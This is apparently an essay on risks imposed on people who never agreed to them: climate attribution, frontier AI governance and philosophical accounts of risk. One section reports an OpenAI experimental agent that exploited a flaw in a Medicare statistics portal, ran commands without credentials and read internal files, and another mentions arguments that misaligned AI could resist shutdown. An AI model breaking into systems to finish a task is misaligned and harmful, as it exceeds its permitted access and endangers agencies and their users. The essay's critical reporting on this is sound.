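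The richest tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, including many ordinary salaried workers in Europe and North America. Their share of the warming also depends on how emissions from investments are assigned. The rich account for more of it if a steelworks' emissions are assigned to its owners than if they are assigned to the people who buy cars and fridges, because company ownership is concentrated in fewer hands than steel products are. There are good reasons for assigning the emissions to owners, who have more influence over how the works runs, but measurement can't settle the choice.

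### What the emitters knew

Most people who burned coal in 1900 had no idea that it would warm the planet, so it seems unfair to blame them, and more so to blame their great-grandchildren. Callahan and Mankin tested how much the starting year matters, using a hypothetical emitter responsible for 5 per cent of world emissions. Counted from 1850, its emissions caused $4.2 trillion in heat losses between 1991 and 2020. The losses fall to $3.3 trillion if the count starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first known successful projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, by which time a scientific consensus was forming. Excluding emissions before 1990 therefore removes about 40 per cent of the losses.

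Excusing early emitters for their ignorance helps some countries far more than others. When the 2022 study began counting in 1960 instead of 1990, the damages attributed to many European countries rose more than fivefold, partly because the harm had longer to build up, while those attributed to developing countries rose only modestly. A later start date therefore reduces Europe's share of the damages and increases China's and India's. Later emitters can't claim the same ignorance, though some may argue that poverty excuses them.

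Fossil-fuel companies have the weakest claim to ignorance. According to research that Callahan and Mankin cite, they had been predicting climate change accurately since the 1970s and later used their money and influence to cast doubt on it. Ignorance clears countries of blame for their early emissions, but they still benefit from them. Britain still has cities, universities and savings that coal helped to pay for, whatever its mill owners knew.

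### What the fuels made possible

Fossil fuels have also benefited people who burned little of them. Farmers in poor countries use fertiliser made with natural gas, and their children receive vaccines developed in coal-powered economies. Many of these farmers gained customers through trade with richer countries. A country that has lost 2 per cent of its income to warming may still be far better off than if nobody had ever mined coal.

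Callahan and Mankin acknowledge that fossil fuels have brought immense prosperity, but they leave it out of their calculations. They argue that the companies have already been paid for the benefits, and that a useful medicine doesn't excuse a manufacturer who fails to warn patients about its side effects. The comparison is only partly apt, because patients take the medicine themselves, whereas many people who suffer from the heat have burned hardly any fuel. Their complaint is therefore stronger than a patient's. On the other hand, governments and drivers who kept buying oil after 1990 had plenty of warning.

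Much of this dispute comes from comparing the present with different alternatives. Suppose average income in a poor country is $2,000, but would have been $1,000 if nobody had ever used fossil fuels and $2,040 if the large emitters had started cutting emissions in 1990. Average income is then $1,000 higher because of fossil fuel use as a whole, and $40 lower because the large emitters did not cut back. Both figures are correct, and the gain does not show that the loss was necessary.

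The $2,040 does not account for the economic effects of cutting emissions, because the attribution studies remove the emissions and keep everything else the same. Defenders of growth can therefore argue that clean energy was expensive in 1990, and that deep cuts might have slowed the world economy enough to cost this country more than the heat did. That argument has become weaker since then. CSIRO reports that 40 economies grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly reducing their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the decade before. A poor country without enough electricity has a better claim to a new gas plant than a rich one does, but the alternatives are now cheaper for both.

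### Exposed people who also emit

A loss of 1 or 2 per cent of income is serious but not catastrophic. The catastrophic risk comes from further warming. Daily Sabah's account of the UN report puts warming by 2100 at 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their latest pledges. Simply scaling up the losses so far cannot predict the damage at those temperatures, because each extra degree does more harm in a place that is already hot, and some changes, such as the melting of permafrost, may be irreversible.

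How badly a heatwave hurts someone also depends on money. An office worker in Delhi can turn on the air conditioning, while a bricklayer in the same city has to work in the heat or lose a day's wages. Money also affects how well countries can protect themselves. The Netherlands can afford sea defences that Bangladesh would struggle to build. Recourse for those who can't protect themselves remains uncertain, despite a UN fund for loss and damage and an opinion from the International Court of Justice.

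The bricklayer may also ride a motorcycle and cook with gas. He has a small say in how much is emitted and benefits a little from the emissions, but he is highly exposed to the warming they cause. Hundreds of millions of people are in a similar position. Nearly everyone contributes to warming, which is not true of nuclear war. No single country can prevent it, because a country that stopped emitting tomorrow would still face the warming that other countries cause. Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) reports that 63 countries reduced their emissions over the past decade while 124 increased theirs.

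This makes it easy for each contributor to point to a larger one. *'We're only 1% of emissions'*, by the British think tank ECIU, found press articles that mentioned their own country's small share in countries including Germany, Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. Together, the countries where people make this claim emit about a fifth of the world's carbon dioxide. The claim is usually accurate, but it doesn't show that the harm is negligible. Callahan and Mankin found that losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, with no level below which emissions are harmless. By their estimate, each 1 per cent of the world's emissions since 1850 caused about $834 billion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020.

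## Who decides how much risk frontier AI may impose?

Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier AI model, whereas almost everyone adds a little to climate change. Training means feeding a system huge amounts of text, images and other data while adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its answers. A leading model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train such models in the United States, as do DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others in China. Developers elsewhere have generally produced less capable models.

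Computing power is concentrated in the same two countries. American companies own or rent most of the world's AI chips, and China comes second. Nvidia, in California, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. A few governments can therefore influence who gets them, as the United States has done with its export controls on China. Most countries have no data centre that could train a frontier model.

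Other countries may still have some influence. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that India, Brazil, Singapore and others could matter more than people assume. They could host data centres used for training, and some already supply workers who rate models' answers. Some have programmers who could adapt models that anyone can download, and all have a voice in international negotiations. But workers who rate answers usually follow the developer's instructions, and a country has no say over a data centre until somebody builds one there.

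### The developers' own limits

Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If the world's airliners fly 100 million hours a year, this allows about one such failure every ten years. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these limits with the capability thresholds that AI developers mostly use.

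A capability threshold is a level of skill in a model at which its developer promises extra safeguards. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer might add filters, monitor users more closely or delay the release. This is a reasonable starting point because there are no accident statistics for new models. But a threshold covers only what the model can do, and the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well everyone else has prepared. A country with good disease surveillance and well-staffed hospitals is at less risk from the same model than a country without them.

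For example, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them.

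Nobody outside OpenAI votes on these thresholds, and OpenAI can change them. It has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce any change and to remain more protective than the competitor. This may be sensible for a company that fears losing customers to a careless rival, but it also lets that rival lower the standard that protects people who never chose either company.

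Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem. Many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. One compares its model with human experts, another with its own previous model, and another with what competitors already sell. Suppose that each new release adds 5 per cent to the existing risk. No single release looks alarming, but after ten the risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times its starting level. A baseline that moves with every release hides this increase, which a fixed limit like the one for aircraft would reveal.

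The European Union and California now impose legal safety requirements on some AI developers. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Under both laws, developers still draft their own risk thresholds. European officials can challenge a framework they consider inadequate, which gives the EU some influence over how much risk a company may take, but officials in countries such as Nigeria and Peru have no such power.

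Few governments have a reliable way to find out when something goes wrong with frontier AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries' readiness for frontier AI. At most seven of them (fewer than 30 per cent) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report's contributors included employees of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which are among the companies that need governing.

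### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model worked as an agent, meaning it could carry out multi-step tasks and use tools such as a web browser. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays the company's explanation. One task was to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI sets such tasks to make its models better at answering users' detailed questions.

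The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then went to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server.

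In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline. All dates in the table are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public |
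| 11 September | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, including 29 after its own staff had recorded the incident. Officials caused some of the later delay. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both agreed. For two weeks after the email, Australians depended on both their own government and an American company to learn what had happened.

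The hack was not a catastrophe. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Human hackers have done Australians far more harm. The 2022 attack on the insurer Medibank compromised personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

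Although the incident was small, it shows the three roles clearly. OpenAI was the main decision-maker. It chose to give an experimental model internet access with fewer safeguards than usual, though it did not tell the agent to break in. It also expected most of the benefit, a more useful product, although its users, including Australians, would share in that. The risk-exposed were Services Australia and anyone whose data a more extensive break-in might have reached. None of them knew the training was happening.

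Services Australia did have some control over its own exposure. It had kept an old system with a serious flaw online, and its staff did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

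Australian officials checked their own logs but still depended on OpenAI for much of their information, and OpenAI's account changed. The email of 10 September said the company had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online's account of that statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Marles had said that the agents' dealings with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system, though it was unclear how much of the system's information was meant to be public.

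Nobody outside OpenAI could have worked this out alone. The company is searching about 50 petabytes of its own data for similar cases, using around 7,000 chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

Australia has at least received an apology and been able to question a senior executive in public. Its government is considering whether the break-in was illegal and whether to require companies to report such incidents, and it plans an AI safety law for 2027. A health ministry in a poorer country might have nobody free to check the logs, and would find it harder to get an American executive to attend a hearing in person.

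### Six ways poorer countries could fare worse

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that this kind of weakness will matter more as AI improves. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they thought might arrive within five to ten years. The Global South is a loose name for the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Abungu and colleagues exclude China and Singapore, which leaves more than 130 countries with little in common beyond some shared difficulties. They describe six ways highly capable AI could make those difficulties worse. Most of their evidence concerns existing technology, and they rely on argument to extend it to highly capable AI.

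Abungu and colleagues begin their economic argument with cheap labour, which has long been the main thing many poor countries could offer the world economy. A bank that pays a call centre in Manila to answer its customers may soon find software cheaper. If robots improve too, factories could move back to rich countries. The dependence on low wages is well documented, and companies have already moved much clerical and computer work abroad. The mass loss of those jobs is a forecast, which Abungu and colleagues take largely from economists' reasoning about trade. They give less attention to how cheap expertise might help a small business in Manila that could never afford a lawyer or an engineer.

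The evidence on war is more direct. Africa had around 31 conflicts involving governments in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Armies already use AI to choose targets and fly drones. One objection is that poor countries' armies and rebels won't be able to afford the best AI weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that outsiders often arm these forces, and point to accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates sent drones and other weapons to the warring sides in Sudan. Prices also fall, as they did for drones. These are good reasons to think such forces will get AI weapons, but it is less certain that AI would make wars more frequent. That claim depends on the argument that leaders will fight more readily when they risk machines instead of soldiers, and on fears of new biological weapons that nobody has yet made with AI.

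Abungu and colleagues make their strongest case on surveillance. They cite reports of governments using AI to watch journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda, Zimbabwe and elsewhere. Many of these countries have weak data protection laws or none, and courts that the government can pressure. They also argue, based on incentives, that AI could make a dictatorship nearly permanent, because a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to shoot protesters but would not have that worry with machines he controls. That is plausible, but they also treat past dictatorship as a strong sign of future dictatorship, even though their own examples include Uruguay, Argentina and Chile, which have all been democracies for more than thirty years.

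The fear of manipulation rests on surveys showing that people in several poorer countries trust AI more than people in rich ones do, and on studies finding that people with less education are more likely to believe false claims about science. Abungu and colleagues infer that an AI system that knows a great deal about its users and talks to them like a friend could mislead such people more easily. None of the research they cite has tested this across countries. Trust may also reflect good experience with AI, and educated people can be misled too.

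Abungu and colleagues can cite experiments for their claims about culture. Language models answer psychological questions much as people in rich Western countries do. One study found that models were biased against places with lower incomes, including most of Africa. Another compared two OpenAI models and found that the later one gave far more secular answers. The researchers attributed the change to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. The models tested are now several generations old. Abungu and colleagues expect local retraining to do little about such biases, but they offer little evidence for this. If governments and employers everywhere adopt a few foreign models, even a mild bias would affect many people.

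The last pathway is mass death, possibly extinction, caused by AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The evidence here is small in scale. For example, one program won a game by exploiting glitches instead of playing well, and more recently the Medicare agent got round a block to answer a question about skin medicines. The case that such behaviour could lead to mass death depends almost entirely on the argument that a system with the wrong goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, and that a capable enough one might succeed. Extinction would kill people in rich countries too, so Abungu and colleagues object here on grounds of control and benefit: people in the Global South would die from a technology that others built and that mainly benefited others.

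In the other five pathways, foreign developers are only some of the decision-makers. A president who buys software to track his critics imposes a risk on his own citizens, and a rebel commander with AI-guided drones endangers his neighbours. Stricter rules in California might keep some tools from reaching them but would not make them use power more responsibly. Local rules are also limited. People can get round a national ban on a foreign chatbot with a virtual private network, which disguises their location, and the computers that run the chatbot may be on another continent.

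In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, and Meta had to change its plans before it could resume. Abungu and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic when they wrote that year that, as far as they knew, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. But Brazil has a large market that Meta wants to keep, and smaller countries have less to bargain with.

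### Gains for people who did not set the aims

Developers say that poor countries have the most to gain. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years and help end most infectious disease, and that sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's present income per person within a decade.

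Average income in China is roughly five times that of sub-Saharan Africa, adjusted for price differences. For sub-Saharan Africa to reach China's current level in ten years, its incomes would have to grow by more than 17 per cent a year, since 1.17¹⁰ is about 4.8. China's own economy grew by about 10 per cent a year in its best decades. Amodei presented such growth as a dream scenario to aim for, and it should not count as an expected benefit when weighing the risks.

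The medical claims are easier to believe, because medicines can help people far from where they were developed. A child in Malawi can benefit from a vaccine even if Malawi owns no AI chips. But medicines sometimes take years to reach poorer countries. Effective HIV drugs reached patients in rich countries in the mid-1990s, while most Africans who needed them waited another decade or longer, and millions died. Abungu and colleagues expect the gains from AI to go mainly to countries with good infrastructure and skilled workers. They also describe how the internet spread through Myanmar, from under 1 per cent of the population in 2011 to about 44 per cent in 2020. Its rapid spread brought information and new ways to earn a living, but also hate speech that inflamed ethnic violence.

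In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) objects to how developers describe these benefits. Barkett compares Amodei's essay with a much shorter one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published at about the same time. Both men present advanced AI as the next stage of human progress, mention the risks, and then return to the benefits. Neither dwells on his company's commercial interests. They emphasize that AI will help people suffering from disease, poverty and dictatorship, but those people have no part in deciding what companies should build or which risks are acceptable. Their suffering also becomes a reason to hurry, so anyone who wants to slow down has to explain why these people should wait.

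This doesn't make the promised benefits false. Very few people helped choose the aims of vaccine research, and billions are glad of the results. The criticism is more serious when applied to the choice of risk. A woman in rural Malawi might accept more danger than Amodei would in return for a malaria cure, or less, and no developer's framework takes her answer into account. The choice of aims also affects which benefits come first, because a company that depends on subscriptions has good commercial reasons to improve its programming assistant before it works on malaria.

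Barkett's evidence is a close reading of two essays. It can show how the two executives argue but, as Barkett acknowledges, not whether they persuade anyone. The two competitors might sound alike simply because both need investors and friendly regulators. Barkett accepts this as part of the explanation, but thinks companies in this position are drawn to such visions whatever their leaders' personalities.

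Barkett also claims that the public in the Global South tends to be more cautious about AI than AI developers are. Surveys that compare poor countries with rich ones give a different impression. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys from 2022 to 2024 that found more optimism about AI and more trust in technology in developing countries. One found especially high trust in Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG later extended that survey to 47 countries. In the 2025 edition, 57 per cent of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones.

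Defenders of AI development can fairly cite these answers. Where doctors and teachers are scarce, a chatbot that gives decent medical advice or explains algebra is worth more than in Zurich, and people who say so may understand their own situation very well. Treating their hope as mere ignorance would be condescending. In Brazil, though, the same research found that people trusted AI far more than they understood it.

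Most of these surveys recruit people online, which in a country such as India over-represents people who live in cities, went to university and own a computer or a good phone. The "emerging economies" in the 2025 survey also include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are wealthy. The pattern was less clear in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that interviewed people face to face in several poorer countries. About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, a similar share to Americans and Italians. A far smaller share of people in India and Kenya had heard a lot about AI than in Germany or Japan.

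The questions were mostly about whether people trust AI or expect it to be useful in everyday life. Nobody, whether in Nairobi or Zurich, was asked what chance of a catastrophe they would accept in return for that usefulness.

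## When may people be exposed to a risk they never agreed to?

People constantly put one another at risk without asking. Someone who drives to work slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and someone who makes toast might start a fire that kills a neighbour. If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at any risk by others, both would be violating it. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, because a society that respected such a right would have to give up almost everything it does.

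Dropping the right altogether is no better. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes someone who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out. This is a pure risk, since no harm follows, but most people would say the gunman violated the sleeper's rights. A passer-by would have been justified in using force to stop the gunman, and a court would be right to punish him.

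The gunman is still to blame if, by luck, he hurts no one. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, makes the same point about an engineer who lets a very heavy load cross a bridge with a 50 per cent chance of collapsing, although she could have reinforced it. She chose badly even if the bridge holds. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a similar case from 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, were not certain that a test explosion would not ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely, and the test went ahead. A report by three of the physicists, dated 1946, still called for more work on the question. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people who ordered the test did not know that. By the same reasoning, eighty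 years without nuclear war don't prove that it was right to run the risk.

### Risks too small to count

The obvious solution is to set a limit and ignore risks below it. Smith puts the chance that making toast will kill a neighbour at around one in billions, while Russian roulette kills about one time in six. Hansson reports that people who propose limits for risks of death mostly choose 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and hardly ever go above 1 in 10,000. He adds that people's acceptance of these levels doesn't make them acceptable.

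In 1974 Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for his defence of individual rights, raised a problem for such limits. People who believe in strong rights hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so it is hard to see why they should think a risk must reach some minimum size to do so. Smith adds a version of Russian roulette in which the gunman picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper's chance of dying is one in 600,000, which is below a limit of one in 500,000. It still seems wrong for the gunman to do this for fun, and right to stop him.

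A limit on each person's risk also ignores how many people are exposed. Suppose a landowner wants to dump a toxic chemical. If he uses a pond he shares with his neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he uses a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. A limit between those two figures would forbid using the pond but allow using the river, even though, if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person downstream is harmed is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Such a limit therefore allows more total harm when a technology can reach more people.

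It can also be impossible to tell whether a risk is below the limit. According to Hansson, studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase in the rate of a disease only if it is about 10 per cent or more. The most common fatal diseases each kill roughly one person in ten, so a chemical could kill one in a hundred people exposed to it without these studies detecting it. That risk is 1,000 times a limit of 1 in 100,000. There are no past cases to count for a nuclear war or the loss of control over an AI system.

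The philosopher David McCarthy sets no limit on the right against risk. He thinks it covers every risk, however small, but that good enough reasons can override it. A dying man may take a stranger's medicine if there is no time to ask, even though he infringes the stranger's right to it. Making toast would also infringe the neighbour's right, but permissibly. Smith objects that a right which gives way to a wish for toast is worth very little. Some defenders of this approach add that every infringement creates a duty to compensate, so the man with the toaster would owe something to everyone in the building each time he used it. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk without an adequate account of where the limit lies.

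McCarthy explains the difference between the revolver and the toaster by intention, since the gunman means to put the sleeper in danger and the man making toast does not. But suppose the gunman doesn't want to endanger the sleeper and pulls the trigger only because someone has promised him a slice of toast. Smith thinks this is hardly any better, and he seems right. A company or government therefore can't defend itself just by saying it never wanted the catastrophe.

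Smith proposes judging risk partly by how abnormal events would have to be for the harm to occur. A toaster would have to malfunction to kill the neighbour, but a loaded revolver can do so while working as designed. On this test, a deliberate nuclear strike looks more like the revolver, and so do heat deaths from burning coal, because warming is the normal result of carbon dioxide in the air. The test is harder to apply to AI. Developers would regard a model that seized power as a malfunction, but many people who fear this outcome expect ordinary training methods to produce it.

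### Adding up the expected deaths

Most professional risk analysts would accept a risk if its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harm, regardless of who receives either. The best argument for this approach is that outcomes average out over many events. Hansson imagines a region that expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, so the belts will save about 100 lives a year. But this argument fails for a single enormous event, such as a nuclear war, because there is no long series of such events over which outcomes could average out.

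Totals also don't show who bears the harm, so an analyst who relies on them could approve a factory that enriches Sweden as a whole while the people living near it breathe all the fumes.

Even so, the expected number of deaths is worth calculating, because it shows how much a tiny risk can matter when everyone is exposed to it. Häggström considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000. He thinks this is a terrible number for one technical product and should weigh heavily in the decision, but he does not treat it as conclusive. Multiplying a tiny chance by a huge loss reminds him of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about whether to rely on such calculations.

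The same method may also favour the developer. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so a model that reduced those deaths by 2 per cent would save 12,000 lives in its first year. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, a supporter of AI could accept Häggström's figure and still conclude that the model's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm. But many estimates are far higher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many people put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, which would mean 800 million expected deaths.

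Including people who are not yet born makes the expected death toll much larger and less stable. Häggström quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, which would raise Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths to 10 billion. Bostrom's larger estimates, which include settling other galaxies, produce trillions of expected deaths from a risk of one in 10³⁰. Häggström thinks crossing a street is riskier than that, because a chance meeting can start a chain of events like the one that began in Sarajevo in 1914. Taking these calculations literally would again lead to paralysis, because people would have to stay at home.

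Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest extinction risk he personally would accept from continued AI development. He sets his at 2 per cent, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to give a limit of his own but believes the present risk is far above Aaronson's, well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time. If each of 35 new models carries a separate 2 per cent risk, every release meets the limit, but the chance of surviving all of them is 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent.

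This calculation assumes that each release brings a separate danger. If the danger came from one unknown fact about how all such models behave, several harmless releases would be evidence that the models are safe, and the total risk would grow more slowly. But a harmless weak model is poor evidence about a much stronger one, so a developer who claims that its risks don't accumulate should have to show why.

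### What each person could reject

T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a set of rules for behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. To find out whether someone could reasonably reject a rule, contractualists compare the strongest complaint that any one person has against it with the strongest complaint that any one person has against the alternatives. They don't add up gains and losses across people, so for contractualists, saving one woman's life takes priority over sparing any number of people a headache.

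Risk complicates this, because the strength of a complaint depends on whether we assess it before or after the harm occurs. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path but never flies. He is one of ten million such people, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts. Debris then hits Jeb, and he loses an arm.

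An *ex ante* contractualist considers the complaints people have before anyone knows the outcome. Each person on the ground can complain only of a tiny chance of injury, while passengers would certainly lose a great deal if governments banned flying, so flying is permissible. An *ex post* contractualist considers the complaints people can be expected to have afterwards. Debris will probably hit about ten of the ten million people, and the chance that it hits at least one is over 99.99 per cent. Anyone it hits will lose a limb so that others can travel, which is a stronger complaint than any passenger's about a missed holiday. On this view, flying is wrong, and so are many other ordinary activities that are almost certain to injure somebody, which again comes close to paralysis.

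*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out a strong argument for the *ex ante* view before criticising it. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are given one of two vaccines. One saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the risky vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child and the safe one only 8. With the risky vaccine, about a thousand children will die from the virus, but doctors could honestly tell every parent that they had chosen what was best for that child.

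Rüger's objection involves 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at the one box with thin glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 with thick glass, whose occupants will survive with scars that reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you know that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists of both kinds tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, shooting at the thin box gives each hostage an expected value of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, while shooting at the others gives each about 9.52. The *ex ante* view then favours killing whoever is in the thin box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make that right.

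Endörfer adds that the *ex ante* view treats Jeb callously. If losing an arm is worth $1 million in compensation, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it is worth $1. Someone who counts only the complaint Jeb has before the outcome is known can explain why he should have received a benefit worth $1 for bearing the risk, but not why he is owed anything like $1 million after losing his arm. Most people would think he is. Full compensation would also make the *ex post* view less severe, because it weakens the complaint of the person who loses an arm.

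This comparison changes for human extinction, which kills everyone or no one. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if it is close to certain that at least one person will suffer it. Harm from aircraft debris is foreseeable in this sense. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is not, despite 80 million expected deaths, because there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies. Where no harm is foreseeable, Endörfer allows that even an *ex post* contractualist might give complaints less weight the less likely the harm is. *Ex post* contractualism, which would ban air travel, may therefore be no stricter than the *ex ante* view about extinction risks.

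That still leaves each person with a large complaint. A 1 per cent chance of death is ten thousand times the chance of Jeb's injury, and death is worse than losing an arm. Someone who gains almost nothing from the gamble could reasonably reject it on either view. No one can be compensated after extinction, so only precautions and benefits in advance could weaken the complaint. Damage from climate change is much more like falling debris. Some people are certain to suffer it, and they or their heirs can be compensated.

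### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and looks for conditions that override it. He proposes a rule, finds a case it gets wrong, and revises the rule. Allowing a risk whenever the total benefit outweighs it would let a factory endanger its neighbours so that others can gain. Requiring that the benefit to the exposed person herself outweigh her risk is too strict, because a pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from most of the cars that pass her.

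But the pedestrian may also drive, or depend on people who do. If everyone may drive, each person accepts some danger from the others in return for the same freedom, and all of them can benefit. People can also exchange different risks. People in one town may breathe fumes from a factory whose products are useful elsewhere, while using products from a factory that pollutes another town. Hansson therefore asks whether the whole system of risk-taking works to each exposed person's advantage.

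This would still permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be living outside society, while another class lives in comfort and safety. Hansson's final criterion therefore also requires the system to be equitable, giving each exposed person a right to a fair share of the advantages. An official who wants to allow a factory must be able to explain to a particular resident, whom Hansson calls Ms Smith, why it is acceptable to expose her, even if the factory's total benefits exceed its risks.

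This is the most promising of these answers, because it allows ordinary traffic without letting one group's profit offset another's danger. But Hansson calls it preliminary and says it needs more detail. He does not say how equal a fair share must be. Whether people gain an advantage also depends on what their situation is compared with. An oil company will prefer to compare the present with a world that never burned coal, while residents of a flooded village will prefer to compare it with a world in which large emitters cut back in 1990.

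With catastrophic technologies, it is also unclear whether there is any exchange to which the criterion could apply. Drivers endanger one another, but people in Malawi do not train frontier AI models that endanger Californians in return. People in Malawi would have to receive something else of comparable value, such as cheaper medicines, and receive it reliably enough to count as part of a system. Supporters of deterrence could argue that peace between the great powers benefits everyone in this way, but that depends on how well deterrence works.

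Another difficulty is that people must survive to benefit from exchanges of risk. Over a lifetime, a person who breathes a little factory smoke can gain from hundreds of other risks that strangers run. An extinction risk threatens all of those future exchanges at once. It seems reasonable to demand a much larger and more certain benefit for such a risk than for any single everyday risk, though Hansson's wording doesn't by itself require this.

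### Why nobody can ask everyone

Before an operation, a surgeon explains the risks, and the patient can refuse. Häggström gives a similar example. A taxi driver reaches a canal bridge that has started to lift and asks his three passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers say no, so he doesn't jump.

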